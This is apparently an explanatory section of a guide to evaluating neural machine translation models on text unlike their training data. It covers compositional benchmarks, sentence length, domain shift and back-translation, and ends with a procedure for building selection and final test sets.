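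## Testing on text unlike the training data

Translation scores, like the loss, describe only the kind of text in the validation set. Suppose a developer sorts all text into kinds, such as medical leaflets or very long sentences. If kind k makes up a share pₖ of the validation tokens and a share qₖ of the tokens that users send, then

validation loss = Σ pₖ Lₖ

loss on users' text = Σ qₖ Lₖ

where Lₖ is the model's loss on kind k. A kind that is missing from the training data is also missing from validation data drawn in the same way, so its pₖ is zero. Its loss could be 2 nats or 10 without changing the training loss, the validation loss or the gap between them.

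Validation loss barely rises when a model does badly on a kind of text that is rare in the validation set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 6 nats on that kind of text and 2 nats on the rest. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the validation tokens, it raises the validation loss by only 0.004 nats, but if it makes up 20% of users' text, it raises the loss there by 0.8 nats.

### Two rules that fit the same data

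In the sentence "The cat behind the dogs slept", the English verb is the same for one animal or several, but German needs "schlief" for the cat and would need "schliefen" for the dogs. A model that matches the verb to its subject gets this right, but one that matches it to the nearest noun produces "schliefen". If the two nouns in every training sentence are both singular or both plural, both rules give the same verb form, so validation sentences of the same kind cannot show which rule the model has learned.

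In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues studied two tasks of this type in artificial English. One was changing the tense of a verb, and the other was turning a statement into a question. In the question task, the wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front instead of the main one. The training and validation sentences fitted both rules, but the test sentences fitted only the correct one.

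They trained models with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 updates, with ten random seeds for each depth. At the best depth, validation accuracy levelled off early. If they had stopped there, average test accuracy would have been below 40% on questions and below 50% on verbs. By the end of training, it had risen to almost 90% on questions and almost 80% on verbs. The shallowest and deepest models rarely or never did this well.

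Longer training does not always lead to the correct rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) repeated the two tasks with 50 random seeds. The training loss and the accuracy on familiar sentences were stable and nearly the same for every seed. On the unfamiliar sentences, accuracy settled at 100% in some runs and at 0% in others, while in the rest it swung up and down between checkpoints.

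The training data strongly affected which rule the models learned. In the question task, the models were also trained to copy statements. All 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule when these included no statements with a clause between the subject and its verb, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". A developer who trains past the early-stopping point therefore still needs to test several checkpoints and seeds on examples where the rules give different answers.

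### New combinations of familiar parts

Three artificial tasks test whether a model can combine parts that it knows in ways it has not met:

| Task | Example input | Correct output | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | "The puppy slept." | A logical formula stating who slept | Known words and phrases in new positions |
| CFQ | "Was M0 a director and producer of M1" | A database query | New combinations of question parts |
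| PCFG | "reverse copy A B C" (shortened) | "C B A" | Longer or new chains of instructions |

In the COGS training data, for example, "hedgehog" is always the subject of its sentence. The test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog."

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, trained Transformers on these tasks. To the list of numbers that represents each token, a Transformer adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The three versions below differ in how they set the starting sizes of the two lists. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

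| Version | COGS validation | COGS new combinations | PCFG validation | PCFG longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers scaled up | 100 | 78 | 92 | 47 |
| No scaling | 100 | 62 | 97 | 63 |
| Position numbers scaled down | 100 | 80 | 96 | 65 |

On COGS, validation accuracy gave no reason to prefer any version, although they differed by up to 18 points on new combinations.

Early stopping reduced accuracy even more. Kim and Linzen, who created COGS, reported 35% accuracy for a Transformer trained with early stopping on ordinary validation data. When Csordás and colleagues turned off only early stopping in the original program, accuracy rose to 65%. With a fixed learning rate, no label smoothing and better scaling, their best model reached 81%. The original set-up was also sensitive to the random seed, and changing the seed from 1 to 2 gave an accuracy of 2.5%.

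COGS has no separate validation set of new combinations, so the effect of these settings had to be studied on the test set itself. The 81% may therefore be slightly too high, though this could hardly explain a rise of 46 points.

A model can score 81% on COGS and still fail every test of new structures. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) reports that 18 of the 21 COGS test categories put new words into familiar structures, and only three test new structures. If the categories are equally large, a model that gets the 18 right and the other three entirely wrong scores 86%. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) describes a later method that showed this pattern, scoring over 99% on the word categories and 0% on the structural ones.

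Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, looked for the cause in one of the structural categories. In the training data, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, and in the test they are subjects. The researchers added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data one after another, but never the combination in the test:

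| Training data | Accuracy on the new structure |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of noun phrase, 60% more sentences | 1.7% |
| Also phrases like "a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% |
| Also adjectives | 26.0% |
| Also relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Also plurals | 69.3% |
| Also more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Also two invented kinds of phrase | 92.4% |

The extra sentences in the first row made no difference because they had the same structures as the original data. The gain from adding verb tenses was well within the variation between seeds, as the researchers had expected, since tenses add nothing to noun phrases. More data can therefore improve performance on unfamiliar structures, but only if it adds variety to the relevant parts of the sentence. These results come from small models trained from scratch. Pretrained language models do well on this COGS category, probably because their training text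 included the structure.

Loss is a poor way to choose a checkpoint for such tests. On the new combinations in COGS and CFQ, Csordás and colleagues found that accuracy and loss rose together, again because the loss on wrong answers grew. On CFQ, the loss on examples that the model never got right rose by more than the loss on the others fell. On PCFG, the test loss fell, rose and fell again, while accuracy rose throughout.

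Longer training and better settings do not always help much. On the three CFQ splits that differ most from their training data, every version of the Transformer averaged about 20%, almost the same as the earlier published result.

### New phrases in real translation

In *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on English-to-Chinese translation. They trained a Transformer on 196,246 simple sentences that use only 2,000 common English words. They then made 2,160 phrases, such as "the dirty car he liked", from words that were frequent in the training data. Fewer than 1% of the phrases occurred in that data. They put each phrase into five sentence frames from the training set.

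The model scored 69.6 BLEU on a random test set and 48.7 on the sentences with new phrases. Some of these sentences are odd, such as one about eating "all of the peanut butter on the ball", and BLEU scores on different test sets are not strictly comparable. Professional translators, whose judgements are better evidence, found that the model mistranslated the new phrase in 27% of the sentences, and that it mistranslated 62% of the phrases in at least one of their five frames.

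Phrases that occurred more than ten times in the training data were always translated correctly. Among the test phrases, the error rate was 4.5% for the shortest, such as "the waiter", and 37% for the longest. Phrases like "the dog he liked" were especially hard because Chinese puts "he liked" before "dog".

BLEU can also miss these errors. In the peanut butter sentence, the model changed the meaning by translating "ball" as "field", but the sentence still scored 61.4.

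### Sentences longer or shorter than in training

Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, first trained small Transformers to edit strings made up of two symbols, using training strings of 11 to 15 characters. The model trained to copy its input was 100% accurate on new strings of those lengths, but its accuracy was 63% on strings of up to 10 characters and zero on strings of 16 to 20. It had not learned to copy in general, but its accuracy would have been perfect on a validation set containing only strings of 11 to 15 characters.

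They then divided a large English–Czech corpus by the length of the Czech side into groups of 1 to 10 tokens, 11 to 20, and so on up to 80, and trained a separate model on each group. Each model did best on test sentences about as long as its training sentences. Its scores fell as the difference in length grew, mainly because it produced translations about as long as those it was trained on. On the shortest sentences, the model trained on 71 to 80 tokens produced translations up to ten times too long.

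One source sentence says that a company does not collect its mail and closed its headquarters in Žižkov, a district of Prague, more than six years ago. The model trained on the shortest sentences left out the place and the date. The model trained on 51 to 60 tokens translated the whole sentence twice, with different wording the second time.

The groups with the longest sentences had fewer than a million pairs each, so a lack of data may explain some of their poor scores. It cannot explain the failure of the models trained on short sentences, which had up to 31 million pairs.

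A developer can create the same problem by accident, for instance by also applying Marian's 50-token limit for training sentences to the validation data. The validation loss will then not measure how well the model translates an 80-token sentence. Fine-tuning on sentences of similar length is also risky. When Variš and Bojar did this to a model that had trained on all lengths, it became worse at other lengths, particularly longer ones.

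One partial remedy is to join shorter sentences into longer training examples. When Variš and Bojar joined sentences of 11 to 30 tokens into examples of 51 to 60, a model trained on these examples did about as well on long sentences as a model trained on genuinely long sentences. Joining sentences of up to 10 tokens worked less well.

Csordás and colleagues changed how the model represents positions. In a task that turns instructions such as "jump twice" into lists of actions, they trained on outputs of up to 26 tokens and tested on longer ones. A Transformer that numbers positions from the start of the text was 30% accurate. One that uses distances between tokens instead was 72% accurate, and one that also shares weights between layers was 100% accurate. All three scored 100% on ordinary validation data.

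### Text from another domain

A domain is a type of text, such as law or film subtitles. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English Transformer on 1.1 million pairs of medical text and tested it on five domains. As a control, they trained another on all five. These are the BLEU scores:

| Test text | Trained on medical text | Trained on all five domains |
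|---|---|---|
| Medical | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Law | 25.3 | 62.3 |
| Software | 17.1 | 44.7 |
| Film subtitles | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Koran | 1.1 | 15.9 |
| Average of the last four | 11.7 | 35.4 |

A developer who had only medical test data would think the two models equally good. The control also helps to separate the effect of unfamiliar text from that of difficult text, and the researchers conclude from it that the other domains are not inherently harder. This seems right for law, where the control scored as well as on medical text. Subtitles and the Koran had low scores even when the model had trained on them, so only part of the drop in those two domains comes from the change of domain.

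A better score on familiar text did not lead to a better score on unfamiliar text either. An older statistical system trained on the same medical data scored 3 points lower than the Transformer on medical text but about the same on the other domains, where it averaged 11.8.

One of the researchers also rated 100 translations per domain without knowing which system had produced them. The Transformer hallucinated in 2% of its translations of medical text and 35% of its translations from other domains, close to the rates Wang and Sennrich later found. It translated "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") as a statement about kidney patients that begins "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected". The statistical system hallucinated in 4% of its translations outside medicine. Those translations were less fluent than the Transformer's, so readers could more easily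 notice that something was wrong.

Hallucinations need to be counted separately from BLEU. *Progressive Translation* (2023) compares two versions of a method in which the model generates intermediate sequences before the final translation. The version with the higher BLEU score on unfamiliar domains did not hallucinate less than the other.

These models were trained from scratch on narrow data. A large language model has probably been trained on text from all five domains, so its scores should fall less when the domain changes. But fine-tuning it on medical text alone could undo some of that advantage, and a medical validation set would not show the decline in other domains.

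### Training data written by a machine

Developers often add machine translations to their training data. In back-translation, they take real text in the target language and have a machine translate it into the source language. They then train the new model to translate the machine's text back into the real text.

In one set of experiments, Ghorbani and colleagues trained English-to-German models only on data of this kind. They collected German web documents, screened out machine-generated ones, and translated the rest into English with a 380-million-parameter model, which gave about 2.2 billion pairs. Training loss kept falling as model size increased. On test sets translated by people, the loss fell as models grew to about 400 million parameters, then rose, so the larger models were overfitting even with this much data.

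The turning point was close to the size of the model that had produced the English text. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from back-translation only if the translating model is at least comparable in capacity, but they did not test this. Repeating the experiment with a smaller or larger translating model would show whether the turning point moves.

The paper does not report the loss on held-out pairs made by the same machine, but it would probably have kept falling. If the machine always translates the German word "Schloss" as "castle", even when it means a lock on a door, the training data will pair "The castle is jammed" with "Das Schloss klemmt". A large model can learn to translate "castle" as "Schloss" even in a sentence about a door. Held-out pairs from the same machine contain the same mistake, so learning it lowers the validation loss. A person would write "The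 lock is jammed", and the model may then give "Schloss" too little probability.

With 2.2 billion training pairs, the training loss and the loss on similar held-out pairs would probably be close. Both could therefore fall as the models grow, while the loss on human text rises.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tried the reverse, using real English text and machine-written German. Even the smallest models reached a loss of roughly 0.16 on this text, or a typical probability of 85% for each correct token. Machine-written text is easy to predict, so a validation loss that low would reflect the data more than the quality of the model.

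### Building the test sets

The following procedure covers all four kinds of change and keeps some of the data for choosing a model:

1. **Compare users' text with the training data.** Look at sentence lengths, sources and the share of words missing from the training data. In the medical experiment, this share was 2% for medical text and 9–20% for the other domains. It is only a rough guide, because the software and Koran texts had similar shares but very different scores.

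2. **Collect real text from each domain.** Use source-original sentences, and have professionals translate them without starting from machine output. Müller, Rios and Sennrich used 2,000 sentences per domain.

3. **Make new combinations.** Choose common words that have consistent translations in the training data, combine them into phrases, and search the training data to confirm that the phrases are absent. Put each phrase in several sentences and remove any that sound unnatural. Li and colleagues also wrote a program that looks up each word's known translations in a dictionary. When it judged a phrase correct or incorrect, it usually agreed with the translators. Nobody can run the search on a language model's undisclosed pretraining data, so recently written text is a safer choice there.

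4. **Cover every length that users need.** Group the sentences by the length of the reference, and include some longer than any in the training data. Report the length of the output divided by the length of the reference, as well as a translation score.

5. **Check the difficulty.** Score another system that has trained on the text's domain, or train a control model on all domains. A low score for both suggests that the text is hard to translate.

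6. **Divide the material into a selection set and a final test.** Csordás and colleagues recommend having both for unfamiliar data, in addition to the ordinary validation and test sets, with the final test harder than the selection set. For instance, the selection set could contain phrases of three words and sentences of up to 80 tokens, and the final test phrases of five words and sentences of up to 120. For domains, keep whole domains apart. If software text is in the selection set, use legal text for the final test, because a model chosen for its results on software may do well on other software text without doing well on anything else.

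7. **Choose the model on the selection set.** Save checkpoints well past the lowest validation loss, from at least three random seeds. Compare them by the share of correct phrases, the translation scores and the number of hallucinations, and look at each group separately. Also set a minimum score on ordinary validation data, so that a gain on rare text does not cost too much on common text.

8. **Run the final test once.** With 500 independent phrases and an error rate of 27%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Several sentences that contain the same phrase are not independent, so count phrases when calculating the margin. If the result leads to changes in the model, the final test has become a selection set, and the next version needs a new one.
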